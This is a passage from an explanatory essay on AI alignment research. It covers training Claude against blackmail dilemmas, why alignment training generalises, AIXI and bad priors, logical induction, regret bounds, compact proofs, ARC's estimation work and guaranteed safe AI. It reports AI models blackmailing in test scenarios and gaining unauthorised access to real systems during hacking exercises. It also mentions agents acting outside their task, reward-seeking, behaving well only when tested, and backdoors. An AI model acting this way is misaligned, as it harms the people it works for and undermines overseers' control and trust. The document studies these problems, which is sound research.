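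The researchers first trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples in which the assistant faced similar dilemmas and refused to misbehave. This cut the average rate of misbehaviour only from 22% to 15%. They then generated new answers with instructions to think about ethics, and removed the instructions before training. The assistant also refused every time in these examples, but it tended to explain its values instead of just ignoring the chance to misbehave. Training on them cut the rate to about 3%, and a larger set of such examples cut it to about 1%.

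In a third kind of training data, the user faces the dilemma and the assistant gives advice. Three million tokens of this data matched the effect of 85 million tokens of dilemmas like those in the test. The model trained on advice also did better in a broader automated audit, whereas training on the test-like dilemmas had not reduced misbehaviour in separate audits.

Training on conversations about ethics helped only if the answers in them were good. In the last step of preparing the data, Claude rewrote each answer to match its constitution, Anthropic's description of how Claude should think and behave. Without this step, the rate of misbehaviour was 19%, almost as high as with no training. The experiments don't fully separate the effect of giving reasons from that of generally better answers, because rewriting changes both.

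Kutasov and colleagues also trained models on documents about the constitution and stories about AIs that behave well, few of which resembled the tests. Together, these cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19% in one experiment. The researchers think Claude had misbehaved partly because it treated the dilemma as the start of a dramatic story and fell back on how fiction portrays AI. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) found support for this in *Alignment Pretraining*. They varied the amount of text about misaligned AI in the pretraining data of models with 6.9 billion weights, and more of it led to worse behaviour.

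Even the successful training left signs that models had learned a good deal about Claude without always acting as Claude. Sonnet 4 misbehaved more when the scenario gave the AI a name other than Claude. Models trained on the constitution also gave different answers when asked what Claude believes and what they themselves believe, and this gap persisted in Claude Opus 4.5.

### Why alignment training "often generalizes poorly"

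In December 2026 Lindsey, who works on interpretability at the same company, wrote that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Kutasov and colleagues' results are largely compatible with this, since a few methods can generalise well even if most don't. They tried many datasets and recommended those that generalised best. Most of the gains disappeared when they changed one step in preparing the data, and their first attempt, training on the test dilemmas, failed in the way Lindsey describes.

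The two may also have different situations in mind. An assistant that has learned to give wise advice has to generalise some distance to resist blackmailing an engineer in a short story, and much further to stay honest during a long hacking exercise with its usual safeguards off. In 2026 Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during such exercises. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes this to poor operational security, and to the models' motivated reasoning and willingness to do harm for the sake of a narrow task.

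*An Alien Mind* (Pachocki, 2026) describes a similar failure, in which OpenAI's agents were involved in an incident with the AI company Hugging Face. The agents kept to a rule against manipulating people, but took other actions that were outside their task and against the spirit of what they had learned elsewhere. We would expect this from case-by-case learning. It also matches, on a small scale, what Soares predicted, since the agents' skill at hacking carried over to a new setting better than their restraint did. But their alignment did not collapse altogether, because they still followed the rule against manipulation.

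Pachocki thinks the two main ways of training for good behaviour have different weaknesses. Developers can reward good conduct while a model learns to complete tasks, but this is unreliable in situations the training did not cover. They can instead build on what the model learned in pretraining, as training on the documents and stories does. This works in a wider range of situations, but the effect may not last through enough training on very hard goals. A model that starts with decent thoughts can learn to distort them until they justify whatever achieves the goal.

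So a disposition can generalise widely and still be easy for later training to remove. Kutasov and colleagues found that the benefits of their documents lasted through reinforcement learning, but that training rewarded harmless behaviour, so it did not test what happens when cheating or harming someone is the easiest way to earn a reward. They say that their methods would not stop a model from learning to cheat in those conditions. If Soares is right that nothing pulls a model's goals back towards what developers want, this should matter most when such behaviour is rewarded. Reward-seeking grew during o3's training, which suggests that the pressure towards it can be strong.

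### Reasons or cases

The results support teaching reasons when developers can't list the situations a model will meet. Suppose a model misbehaves in 20% of difficult situations, and developers can train it on a tenth of them. If that cuts misbehaviour to 1% in those cases and changes nothing elsewhere, the overall rate is still 18.1%. Teaching a disposition that lowers the rate to 5% everywhere would be much better. But if one of the trained cases is a request for help with a biological weapon, 5% is far worse than 1%, and developers should train on that case as well. Kutasov and colleagues consider direct training sensible for narrow problems such as a particular jailbreak, and got their best results by combining explanations with examples.

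Training on particular failures can also generalise further than the blackmail experiment suggests. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents look for ways to reduce each of ten failures separately, including deception and sycophancy. The best methods also worked on a benchmark the agents had not used, in long conversations designed to provoke the failure, and in models up to 4.7 times as large. A model trained against deception can evidently learn to avoid more than the specific lies it was trained on, though this doesn't show that it would refuse a different kind of misbehaviour, such as breaking into a computer.

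Varied training helps even when the variety looks irrelevant. Kutasov and colleagues took ordinary conversations in which a user makes a harmful request and added descriptions of tools that were no use for the request. Models trained on these conversations improved faster on the dilemmas. Perhaps models trained without the descriptions had partly learned to be harmless only when there were no tools, a narrower lesson than intended. Developers are unlikely to notice a condition like this until they test a model where it doesn't hold.

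Such tests are informative only if developers don't train on them. Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on dilemmas like those in the blackmail test, and its blackmail rate fell almost to zero. But in situations very different from that training, it misbehaved much more often than Opus 4.5, which had not trained on those dilemmas. Someone who looked only at the blackmail test would have thought the two models were about equally safe. Pachocki thinks there is no satisfactory theory of generalisation and doesn't expect one soon without help from more powerful AI, so he considers being able to check alignment methods arguably more important than the methods themselves. However, developers can run these checks only on existing models, and Soares's warning is about a model with abilities far beyond those of existing models.

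## What could be proved about AI built on a compact theory of intelligence?

Developers can test only the models they have, but a mathematical proof can cover systems that nobody has built yet. Such a proof defines an agent and what counts as doing well, adds assumptions about the world, and derives a theorem. Anyone relying on the theorem then has to ask how far a real system and its surroundings differ from those in the proof.

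*Universal Intelligence* (2007), the paper in which Legg and Hutter defined their measure of intelligence, describes a game that has all of these parts. Someone tosses two coins, and a player who correctly guesses the number of heads wins a dollar. Suppose we define good play as a high average win and assume that the coins are fair. One head comes up half the time, so we can prove that always guessing one head wins 50 cents a round on average and that no strategy does better. If each coin lands heads 90% of the time instead, the proof is still valid, but the strategy wins only 18 cents a round on average, while always guessing two heads would win 81 cents.

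### The Legg–Hutter measure

Legg and Hutter wanted a definition of intelligence that would apply to any agent. Their full formula is

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) V_μ^π

Here Υ(π) is the intelligence of agent π, and the sum covers every environment μ that a computer could simulate and whose rewards add up to at most 1. V_μ^π is the total reward the agent can expect in μ. K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, or description length, in bits. Each extra bit halves an environment's weight, so one with a 10-bit description counts 1,024 times as much as one with a 20-bit description.

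The weights express Occam's razor, the preference for the simplest explanation that fits the data. Most people would continue the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10. But the formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also gives 2, 4, 6 and 8 for the first four values of k, and gives 58 for the fifth. Legg and Hutter think an intelligent agent should expect 10, and their measure rewards agents that do. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) welcomes the attempt to define intelligence by performance in many environments but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor.

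The measure favours breadth. Deep Blue scores very low because it can only play chess, and a crude program that records which actions have led to reward scores higher. Nobody can calculate the scores exactly, because no program can compute K.

### AIXI in one line

AIXI is the agent with the highest possible score on this measure. Hutter (2012), in *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, defines the action a_k that it takes at step k as

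a_k = arg max_(a_k) Σ_(o_k r_k) … max_(a_m) Σ_(o_m r_m) [r_k + … + r_m] Σ_q 2^(−ℓ(q))

At each step AIXI takes an action a, then receives an observation o and a reward r, until the last step, m. Each q is a program that could be producing everything AIXI experiences, and ℓ(q) is its length in bits. The final sum gives the weight of one possible history. It includes only programs that output exactly that history's observations and rewards when a general-purpose computer U runs them on AIXI's actions. The other sums average over what might happen, each "max" means that AIXI will choose the best action at a later step, and "arg max" gives the current action with the best result.

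For example, suppose only two programs fit what AIXI has seen so far, one of 10 bits and one of 12. The shorter one gets four times the weight of the longer one, or 80% of the total. If action A earns a reward of 1 under the shorter program and nothing under the longer one, its expected reward is 0.8. If action B earns 3 under the longer program and nothing under the shorter one, its expected reward is 0.6, so AIXI chooses A.

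Hutter thinks human intelligence is probably messy but sees no reason why ideal rational behaviour should lack a simple description. He points out that the rule z → z² + c takes a few symbols to write and produces endlessly detailed fractals. AIXI is the strongest support for the claim that a well-defined ideal of rationality exists. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin et al., 2026) states that no agent has a higher expected reward than AIXI, averaged over all computable environments with AIXI's weights.

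But no computer can run AIXI. A program could approximate AIXI's next action more and more closely, but it could never confirm that it had found the right one. Researchers have built a scaled-down approximation, which learned to play tic-tac-toe, Pac-Man and a simple form of poker by trial and error, without being told the rules.

### How a bad prior makes AIXI stupid

AIXI's prior, the weights it gives to programs before it has seen anything, depends on the choice of the computer U. This choice hardly matters for pure prediction, because switching computers adds at most a constant number of mistakes. Leike and Hutter (2015) proved in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* that no such bound holds for AIXI.

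Their proof starts with any behaviour that a program could carry out, such as doing nothing. They describe a world ν that looks perfectly ordinary as long as the agent does nothing, but gives it zero reward forever once it does anything else. They then mix this world with AIXI's original mixture of worlds, ξ:

ξ′ = ½ν + (ε/2)ξ

If ε is 0.01, the threatening world has about 99% of the total weight. AIXI therefore expects less than 1% of the maximum reward from disobeying, and it will do nothing as long as it expects more than that from obeying. Experience can't correct this, because the two parts of the mixture make identical predictions as long as AIXI obeys. It would have to disobey to find out that the threat was empty, whereas a predictor sees the right answer whatever it guesses.

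The new prior still gives every computable environment some weight, so it meets the formal requirements. An AIXI with such a prior can score arbitrarily close to the minimum on the Legg–Hutter measure if the measure uses a different computer. The measure's computer can also be chosen so that an agent that does nothing scores almost as high as any agent can. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) describes another prior that stops a computable version of AIXI from acting.

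Leike and Hutter also undermined an older result. Hutter had proved that AIXI is Pareto optimal, meaning that no other agent does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. But they showed that every agent is Pareto optimal, because for each agent there is an environment that rewards only the choices that agent makes. They concluded that AIXI is a relative theory of intelligence that depends on the choice of U.

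They call their bad priors unnatural, and nobody would choose one on purpose, but there is no accepted definition of a natural prior. One could require that U and some standard computer can each run the other's programs with only a short translator. A bad prior can still meet this requirement. With ε = 0.01, seven bits are enough for one translator, and the other mainly has to describe the favoured behaviour, which takes few bits if that behaviour is doing nothing. The requirement also leaves open which computer should be the standard. AIXI is therefore a family of ideals, some of them terrible, and a safety proof would have to specify which one it is about. Genewein and colleagues suggest that training on large amounts of real data may help in practice. That would probably avoid absurd priors, but the guarantee would then depend on the data.

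AIXI also treats its own reasoning as happening outside the world. It considers only computable environments, and since it is not computable, none of them contains AIXI or another agent like it. A theorem about AIXI therefore doesn't cover a machine that could damage its own hardware or must deal with copies of itself. In *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) set out to prove when AIXI fails in such situations. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) develops a version of the theory for agents that are part of their world and share it with other agents.

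### Beliefs as market prices

A real reasoner has limited time to think, but ordinary probability theory does not account for this. If the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7, that fact follows logically from any true statement, including 1 + 1 = 2. Probability theory requires us to be at least as confident in a conclusion as in any statement that implies it, so we would have to be as sure of the digit as of 1 + 1 = 2, even if we had never calculated it.

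*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) proposed a standard that reasoners with limited time can meet. It treats a reasoner's probabilities as prices in a market. A share in a statement pays $1 if the statement is true and nothing if it is false, so a probability of 30% means anyone can buy or sell the share for 30 cents. Each day a slow theorem prover publishes more proofs, and the reasoner announces new prices. A trader exploits the market if its possible profits grow without limit while its possible losses stay bounded. A reasoner meets the standard, called the logical induction criterion, if no trader exploits the market using a strategy that a computer can work out reasonably quickly (in polynomial time).

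This has surprisingly strong consequences. For example, the price of each statement must eventually settle. If a price kept falling below 40 cents and rising above 60, a trader could keep buying a share at the low price and selling it at the high one forever, gaining at least 20 cents each time at little risk. Similar arguments show that the reasoner will learn to give a probability of about 10% to statements such as "the nth digit of π is a 7" for large n, if there is no quick way to predict the digits. In a shorter account, *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience*, Garrabrant and colleagues (2017) list twelve properties people have wanted from such a reasoner. They designed theirs to have two of them, computability and resistance to exploitation, and the other ten followed. This is good evidence that at least part of rational thought follows from a compact principle.

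They also proved that such a reasoner exists, by describing a program. Each day it combines a growing list of traders, gives each a limited budget, and searches by brute force for prices at which together they can gain at most 2^(−n) dollars on day n, so their total gain never reaches $1. Garrabrant and colleagues call the result "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical". The program wastes computing power and doesn't make decisions, even about what to think about next.

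The guarantees also concern the long run. No program can calculate in general how long a logical inductor will take to become confident in a provable statement, because such a program could be used to decide which statements are provable, and no program can do that. Changing a logical inductor's prices on any finite number of days also doesn't stop it from meeting the criterion. A reasoner could therefore hold absurd beliefs for a million days and still qualify, so the criterion doesn't protect anyone who relies on the reasoner during that time.

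### Regret in a partly understood world

Regret bounds can show how well an agent does within a fixed time. An agent's regret is how much less reward it earns than it could have earned if it had known the relevant facts from the start. If the regret after T rounds is √T, for example, the agent has lost 100 points after 10,000 rounds, or 0.01 points per round, and 1,000 points after a million rounds, or 0.001 points per round.

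Most bounds of this kind assume that one of the agent's hypotheses describes the world completely. That is unrealistic when the world contains people and other AI systems as complicated as the agent. In Kosoy's infra-Bayesian theory, a hypothesis can describe some features of the world and leave the rest open. It gives a set of possible probabilities for the outcomes of each action instead of a single one, and the agent prepares for the worst case in the set.

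Kosoy and Pathak (2026), in *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits*, apply this to bandit problems, in which a learner repeatedly chooses among options and sees the outcome. They define regret as

R_T = T V* − E[Σ r(x_t, y_t)]

In round t the learner chooses x_t, sees the outcome y_t and gets the reward r(x_t, y_t). E is the expected total reward over T rounds. V* is the highest average reward that anyone who knew the true hypothesis could guarantee in a round, whatever an adversary did within its limits. Suppose the true hypothesis is that option A gives between 0.4 and 0.9 on average and option B gives 0.5. Then V* is 0.5, and a learner that always chooses B has no regret, even if A would have given 0.9 every time. An agent can meet this modest standard without a complete model of its world.

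Kosoy had already shown that regret of about √T is possible for a large class of these problems, but not that a computer could achieve it in a reasonable time. Kosoy and Pathak found a special case, with linear rewards and constraints, in which a computer can. A simpler version of their learner keeps a region of outcomes it treats as possible and chooses the option with the best worst case within that region. When the average outcome over a block of rounds falls outside the region, the learner enlarges it. Its regret grows roughly as T^(2/3), and their full method reduces this to about √T, which is close to the best possible. They also proved that several slightly more general problems are NP-hard, so there is probably no fast method that solves them in every case.

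Kosoy and Pathak describe their result as a small step towards solving alignment. In a bandit problem, a choice in one round doesn't affect the options in the next, so the learner can't make an irreversible mistake. *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (2025) also deals with problems in which actions change the state. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) compares agents based on the theory with conventional ones. The theory is advancing, but the proofs that come with fast algorithms still concern problems much simpler than running a company or doing research.

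### Scientist AI

In 2025 Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, and his colleagues proposed Scientist AI, a system that would use Bayesian reasoning to explain the world without pursuing goals in it. One part would generate theories that fit the data, and another would answer questions by weighing what the theories predict. People could use it for research or to block another AI's actions when they are too likely to cause harm.

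Bengio and others had studied what such a guard could guarantee in a 2024 paper, *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* Suppose the true theory is among those the guard considers and has a prior probability of 1 in 1,000. Unlucky data can lower that probability, but if the guard updates its probabilities exactly, there is at least a 99% chance that the true theory's probability never falls below 1 in 100,000. The guard could therefore check every theory above that level and use the highest estimate of harm, which would give it at least a 99% chance of never underestimating the risk. But as many as 100,000 theories could be above that level, and if one of them predicts disaster from almost any action, the guard will block nearly everything.

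Bengio founded a non-profit, LawZero, in 2025 to develop Scientist AI. A practical version would have to use neural networks to approximate the Bayesian calculation, and the bound above doesn't cover the errors this introduces. Genewein and colleagues, who include Legg and Hutter, discuss the related idea of training a large network to approximate AIXI's ideal predictor. They think this could work in principle with a large enough network and a good enough training method. But in June 2026 they still described connecting the theory to deep learning as an open problem, and they think people may build superintelligence before anyone solves it.

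It may also be hard to keep such a system from becoming part of an agent. Genewein and colleagues note that the predictor could do most of what AIXI does, and that adding a planner to a good enough predictor should produce a general agent. If someone repeatedly asks Scientist AI which action would best achieve a goal and carries out the answer, the combination pursues that goal. Its safety would depend on who can ask questions and what they do with the answers.

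### From theorem to safety

A proof can be correct but cover the wrong property. Leike and Hutter discuss an agent that explores enough to overcome any bad prior. In every computable environment, its average performance eventually approaches the best possible from wherever it has ended up. But it sometimes has to take actions that, by its own estimate, are probably very damaging or dangerous. It can also meet the standard by falling into a trap it can't escape, because every action there is equally good. Regret bounds have a similar limitation. Kosoy and Pathak's learner is given the reward function from the start, so if that function leaves out something people care about, low regret only shows that the learner pursues the wrong goal well.

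A practical system will also only approximate the ideal, and small errors can matter a lot when an agent searches for the best plan. Suppose a predictor is badly wrong about one plan in a million and rates those plans above all others. It is almost always accurate on a random plan, but a planner that compares ten million plans will find about ten of the bad ones and choose one of them. A bound on the predictor's average error would not rule this out, so the designers would need a bound that holds for the plans the agent selects.

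The same problem arises if designers write a planner that follows the theory exactly but train a network to supply its predictions. They can prove that the planner chooses well given correct predictions, but the network's predictions may be correct only in situations like those it was trained on. The hardest part of the safety argument is then about the network, and a theory of ideal agents helps little with that.

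Kosoy argues that a theory can be useful without covering every detail. Engineers don't derive a whole car from the laws of physics, but they would find it much harder to build a safe one without mechanics and thermodynamics, especially if the dangerous faults are too rare to show up in tests. A fault that makes a car explode on one trip in 100,000 has about a 90% chance of not appearing in 10,000 test trips. She also points to cryptography, where people once relied on trial and error. Cryptographers still can't prove outright that most of their methods are secure, but they can prove that many are secure if a few well-studied conjectures are true. She hopes for AI algorithms with guarantees of this kind, or at least provably safe but slow ones that engineers could imitate.

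Ngo again compared a theory of intelligence to the theory of evolution, which doesn't help anyone build a better bird. He expected an abstract theory of intelligence to yield conclusions that are true but not much use for safety, such as that agents achieve less when other agents oppose them.

The theorems proved so far are useful, mostly as warnings. Leike and Hutter showed that an agent can reason perfectly from its prior and still behave terribly, so anyone who argues that an AI will be safe because it is Bayesian has to address its prior and how it explores. A designer can use this warning without building anything like AIXI. A positive guarantee is much harder to use because its assumptions have to hold for the system people actually build. Cryptographers can usually get close to meeting this requirement because they write the algorithm themselves and can check it line by line against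 the proof. AI developers could do the same only if they found a practical algorithm that was simple enough to write down and did not leave the important decisions to a trained network.

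## What can be proved about a network made of many learned rules?

Theorems about idealised agents don't cover the trained networks that make the important decisions in current AI systems. Developers can still get some assurance about a network that nobody can describe briefly. The simplest way is to test it many times and count the failures.

### Three thousand tests without a failure

If a model fails on a fraction p of inputs, its chance of passing n independent tests is (1 − p)^n. With p = 0.1% and n = 3,000, that is about 5%. A developer who sees no failures in 3,000 tests can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 0.1%. In general, n tests without a failure put the rate below about 3/n at the same confidence. The calculation uses no information about the network, so it works as well for a bag of heuristics as for a compact algorithm.

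It is much less useful for rare disasters. A model that handles a million requests a day could fail 1,000 times a day and still be within the limit. To bring the limit down to one in a billion, the developer would need about three billion tests without a failure.

The limit also applies only to inputs drawn in the same way as the tests. Suppose a model fails whenever a request contains a certain phrase, and one request in 100,000 contains it. Then 3,000 tests have a 97% chance of missing the problem. The developer's limit is correct, since the failure rate is only 0.001%. But if an attacker finds the phrase and puts it in every request, the model fails every time. After a distribution shift, the developer can still give a limit only if someone can show how large the shift is. For example, if no input has become more than ten times as likely as before, the failure rate is at most ten times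 as high, but nobody can guarantee that an attacker's inputs will meet that condition.

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, give a less hostile example. A self-driving car that covers a million miles safely probably fails less than about once per million miles, but that may change once other drivers get used to it and drive more aggressively around it. They advise developers to assume such shifts will happen, because powerful AI will itself create new situations. A system might also recognise when it is being tested and behave well only then.

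### Proofs about the weights

A proof based on a network's weights can cover inputs that nobody has tested. The simplest proof runs the network on every possible input. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) looked for shorter proofs. They trained 151 small transformers to pick the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. The models were right on 99.92% of inputs on average, which a computer can check directly because there are only 64^4, or about 16.8 million, possible inputs. But a language model that reads 1,000 tokens from a vocabulary of 100,000 has 100,000^1000 = 10^5000 possible inputs, too many for any computer to test.

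The researchers first worked out how the small models do the task. Each model has a single attention step and no layers of neurons. The attention step gives larger numbers more weight. Each increase of 1 multiplies the weight by about 3.4, so 50 gets more than 200,000 times as much weight as 40. The model then copies the number with the most weight.

Knowing this let them cover many inputs at once. If a model gives the right answer for 20, 20, 50, 41 and for 35, 35, 50, 41, along with a few similar sequences, it must also be right for 20, 35, 50, 41. A proof therefore only has to check sequences with at most three different numbers. Even shorter proofs replace parts of the model with simple approximations. To be valid, they must assume that whatever the approximations leave out has the worst possible effect on the model's answers.

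| How the proof works | Approximate number of operations | Average accuracy it guarantees |
|---|---|---|
| Runs the model on every input | 140 trillion | 99.9% |
| Checks only sequences with at most three different numbers | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Uses everything the researchers knew about the model | 2 million | 70.2% |
| The same, with cruder assumptions about the worst case | 2 million | 34.9% |

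The second proof takes about a four-millionth of the work of the first and lowers the accuracy bound by less than five percentage points. It also helps with distribution shift, because it shows that the model is right on particular sequences, however often they occur. The third proof is 16 times shorter than the second but lowers the bound by another 25 points. The bound falls because the researchers' explanation doesn't fully match what the models do, not because the models are less accurate. Among proofs of the same type, the bound was tighter for models that the approximation fitted better. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) therefore treats compact proofs as a way to test any explanation of a network, since a good explanation should give a tight bound with little computation.

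The main obstacle is error without any known structure. The attention step multiplies several tables of numbers, each made up of a simple pattern plus a little noise. In the real model, the noise mostly cancels out, but a proof has to allow for it adding up in the worst way unless someone can explain why it doesn't. If 10,000 errors of size 0.001 have random signs, their total is typically about 0.1, but in the worst case it is 10. Errors can also grow from layer to layer, and an error that at worst doubles in each of 30 layers could grow a billionfold. When Gross and colleagues approximated each table separately, the worst-case error was orders of magnitude larger than the real one, and the proof guaranteed almost nothing. They suspect that there is often no short explanation for why such errors don't build up.

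This is discouraging for anyone who hopes to prove things about a bag of heuristics. Othello-GPT's early layers often misclassify who owns a square, and later layers correct them. A proof that the network plays legally would have to show that, on every board where these errors matter, they are corrected before the network outputs a move. Even a compact algorithm isn't enough for a short proof if the rest of the network adds noise. These results therefore set a demanding standard for the claim that the learned solution is simple, because everything that affects the answer has to be simple, including the noise.

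One way to avoid the leftovers is to replace the network with code that can be proved correct. In the talk *Provably Safe AI*, the physicist Max Tegmark describes an automated method that analyzes a network trained to add and writes the algorithm the network has learned as Python code. His group then proved that the code adds any numbers correctly, including numbers far outside the training data. This approach could work only for tasks where what the network has learned fits into a manageable program.

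### Estimates that need not be proofs

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which funded the work on compact proofs, no longer insists on proof. It wants to estimate from a network's weights how often the network will do something dangerous. ARC's *Competing with sampling* gives a simple case. Suppose a model's output is catastrophic only when three conditions hold, and each holds for one input in a million. If the conditions are independent, the probability of a catastrophe is

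10^(−6) × 10^(−6) × 10^(−6) = 10^(−18)

About three million samples are enough to estimate the three probabilities separately, whereas waiting for a catastrophe to turn up in random tests would take about 10^18.

The estimate could be far too low if the conditions are not independent. Suppose the model has a backdoor that brings about all three at once on one input in ten million. Each condition can still hold for one input in a million, but the true probability of a catastrophe is at least 10^(−7), a hundred billion times the estimate. Unlike a failed proof, which shows that something is missing, a mistaken estimate could look reassuring. ARC conjectures that such a coincidence always has a reason in the network's structure, and that an estimator can use an explanation of this structure as an extra input. The method depends on this conjecture.

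ARC calls its estimates "mechanistic" but has no formal definition of the term. Roughly, a mechanistic estimate never relies on the assumption that unobserved behaviour resembles observed behaviour. Suppose a network takes 100 yes-or-no values, and everything known about its structure suggests an average output of 0. If it then outputs 1 on a hundred random inputs, ordinary sampling would suggest an average of about 1. A mechanistic estimate would stay close to 0, because the samples cover only a hundred of about 10^30 possible inputs, and no explanation covers the rest. This makes sense for a model that might behave well in tests in order to pass them, though it seems perverse for an ordinary program.

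ARC expects networks to be far too complicated for people to understand fully, so it doesn't require explanations to be readable and allows them to be about as large as the network itself. Its approach could therefore work even if the learned solution is a bag of heuristics. But the explanation may be hard to find in a finished network, because most cryptographers believe that a program can be scrambled so thoroughly that nobody could efficiently learn from the code how it works. ARC therefore plans to watch the network during training and record each piece of structure as it forms.

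Its main result so far is in ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs*, which covers networks of plain neuron layers with random weights. The algorithm starts with a statistical summary of all the inputs and works out how each layer changes it, without running the network on any input. For instance, suppose a neuron's input follows a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and the neuron passes on positive values and turns negative ones into 0. Its average output is then 1/√(2π), or about 0.40. The algorithm also tracks how neurons vary together. ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for expectations of random products* describes the general pattern, in which exact calculations alternate with simplifications that keep the summary from growing exponentially.

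On networks with four hidden layers of 256 neurons, the algorithm sometimes matched sampling's accuracy using less than a hundredth of the arithmetic. With about as much arithmetic as sampling, it sometimes estimated probabilities to within 30% even when they were a hundred times too small for sampling to detect. It often took longer to run, because nobody had optimised it for real hardware. One commenter on *ARC progress update matching sampling* objected that simple random sampling is a weak baseline compared with methods such as importance sampling, which draws suspicious inputs more often and then corrects for the oversampling. The reply was that a mechanistic estimator should be able to beat every sampling method, but nobody has shown this for trained networks.

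The result covers random networks, which have learned nothing, so it is a long way from applying to a language model. Training creates patterns that a simple statistical summary leaves out. When ARC announced a contest to improve the algorithm, with at least $100,000 in prizes, it acknowledged that its methods break down in deeper networks and that even tiny trained networks are difficult. In 2026 one of ARC's researchers wrote that the organisation did not fully understand a single non-trivial example of how to use a network's structure to improve an estimate, and that continued failure would be "a huge red flag". ARC also needs a precise definition of a catastrophe, but it has given this little attention recently. Christiano calls ARC's agenda "an ambitious bet" in *Returning to ARC*.

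### Guaranteed safe AI

Dalrymple and colleagues propose a way to get safety guarantees without having to explain how the AI works. Their approach, which they call guaranteed safe AI, has three parts. A world model describes mathematically how the AI's outputs affect its surroundings. A safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. A verifier then proves that the AI meets the specification if the world model is right, or at least proves an upper bound on the probability that it doesn't.

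Suppose a network controls the flow of water into a reservoir that holds 100 units and now contains 80. According to the world model, people will use between 2 and 5 units in the next hour. The specification is that the reservoir must not overflow. In the worst case people use only 2 units, so the verifier can approve any inflow up to 22 units and block anything higher. It doesn't matter whether the network chose the inflow by a neat calculation or by thousands of learned rules. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest describing people by a set of possible behaviours and checking that the system is safe for all of them, so the world model doesn't have to predict exactly what people will do. Kosoy's agents prepare for the worst case in much the same way.

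The guarantee fails if the world model is wrong. If a pipe blocks and nobody can use any water, an approved inflow of 22 units makes the reservoir overflow. One can allow for such errors. If the world model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a plan that is provably safe in the model for n steps is safe in reality with probability at least

(1 − ε)^n

With ε = 0.1% and 1,000 steps, this is only about 37%.

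The approach needs a manageable theory of the part of the world that the AI affects, but not of the AI itself, so someone who fully accepts the heuristics view can support it. That part of the world is easy to describe for an AI that manages a reservoir. It is harder to describe for a chatbot, because whether advice does harm can depend on many facts about the person who follows it and their life.

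### Objections from the physical world

In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024), Andrew Dickson argued that formal verification will not produce strong guarantees against the most serious AI threats in the near term. A proof is about symbols, so its conclusion holds in the world only as far as the symbols match the world. Dickson's example is the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021. Engineers used formal verification to show that bugs would not make the onboard software fail, but they proved nothing about the landing itself. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and Dickson cites an analysis that attributes roughly 20% of the risk to software, so removing all the software risk would lower the failure rate only to about 40%.

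Biology is much harder to model than a landing. Dickson thinks that to predict precisely how a new virus affects people, researchers would have to simulate it inside a human body over several years. In 2022 a leading simulation covered 20 minutes in the life of one unusually simple cell, and a human body has about 36 trillion cells. A simulation also needs measurements of the starting state, and mapping one-millionth of a human brain produced 1.4 petabytes of data. Even if a machine comes with a proof, its buyer can't easily check that the proof describes that machine.

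One reply to Dickson was that the proposals he criticised often aim to prove narrower properties, such as that a DNA synthesiser can't make certain pathogens. The synthesiser could check every order against a list of forbidden sequences, and nobody would have to simulate a human body. This reply is fair, but the narrower guarantee also gives less protection, since the machine might still make a dangerous virus that isn't on the list.

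Dalrymple and colleagues had already answered the objection that the world is too complex to model. They argued that if an AI can carry out complicated plans reliably enough to endanger humanity, sufficiently accurate world models must be possible. This is only partly convincing, because the AI's predictions could come from another trained network that nobody can audit, and a verifier that relied on such a network would inherit its mistakes. Their better answer is that every method of making AI safe relies on assumptions about the world, and a world model at least makes them explicit.

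In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds agrees that the biology is far beyond current science. He likes the idea of using AI to write verified software, but thinks it can't replace work on AI safety, partly because a world that used only such tools would lose out to developers of generally capable AI. Christiano had the same worry about MIRI's search for principled AI.

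### The UK's Safeguarded AI programme

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has backed these ideas with £59 million, according to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*. Dalrymple directed the programme when it began in 2024. The original plan was to show that frontier AI could do useful work in areas such as energy under mathematical guarantees. ARIA hoped this would persuade people to deploy powerful AI only behind a "gatekeeper" that verifies what the AI does.

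The plan has changed a great deal since then. In November 2025 the programme cancelled its machine-learning track, which would have developed specialised AI systems to use its tools. Dalrymple explained in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that he now expected ordinary frontier models to gain many of the necessary abilities soon anyway. ARIA moved the track's £18 million to the tools, and later dropped a planned second round of projects on physical systems. Nora Ammann, who now directs the programme, writes in *Safeguarded AI*, a revised plan from May 2026, that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely. The programme is due to end in late 2027. It is building open-source tools that let large numbers of AI agents write and verify software, starting with cybersecurity.

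ARIA attributes these changes to the speed of AI progress, not to objections like Dickson's, but the programme has moved towards problems where those objections are weakest. A program's code already describes exactly what it should do when the hardware works, so verifiers need to do much less modelling than they would for a virus. There is also a good precedent in seL4, an operating system core that engineers had proved correct and that withstood sustained attacks by testers, including aboard a helicopter. Software like this would make it harder for a dangerous AI to break into critical systems, but it wouldn't show that any particular AI is safe.

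### When AI writes the proofs

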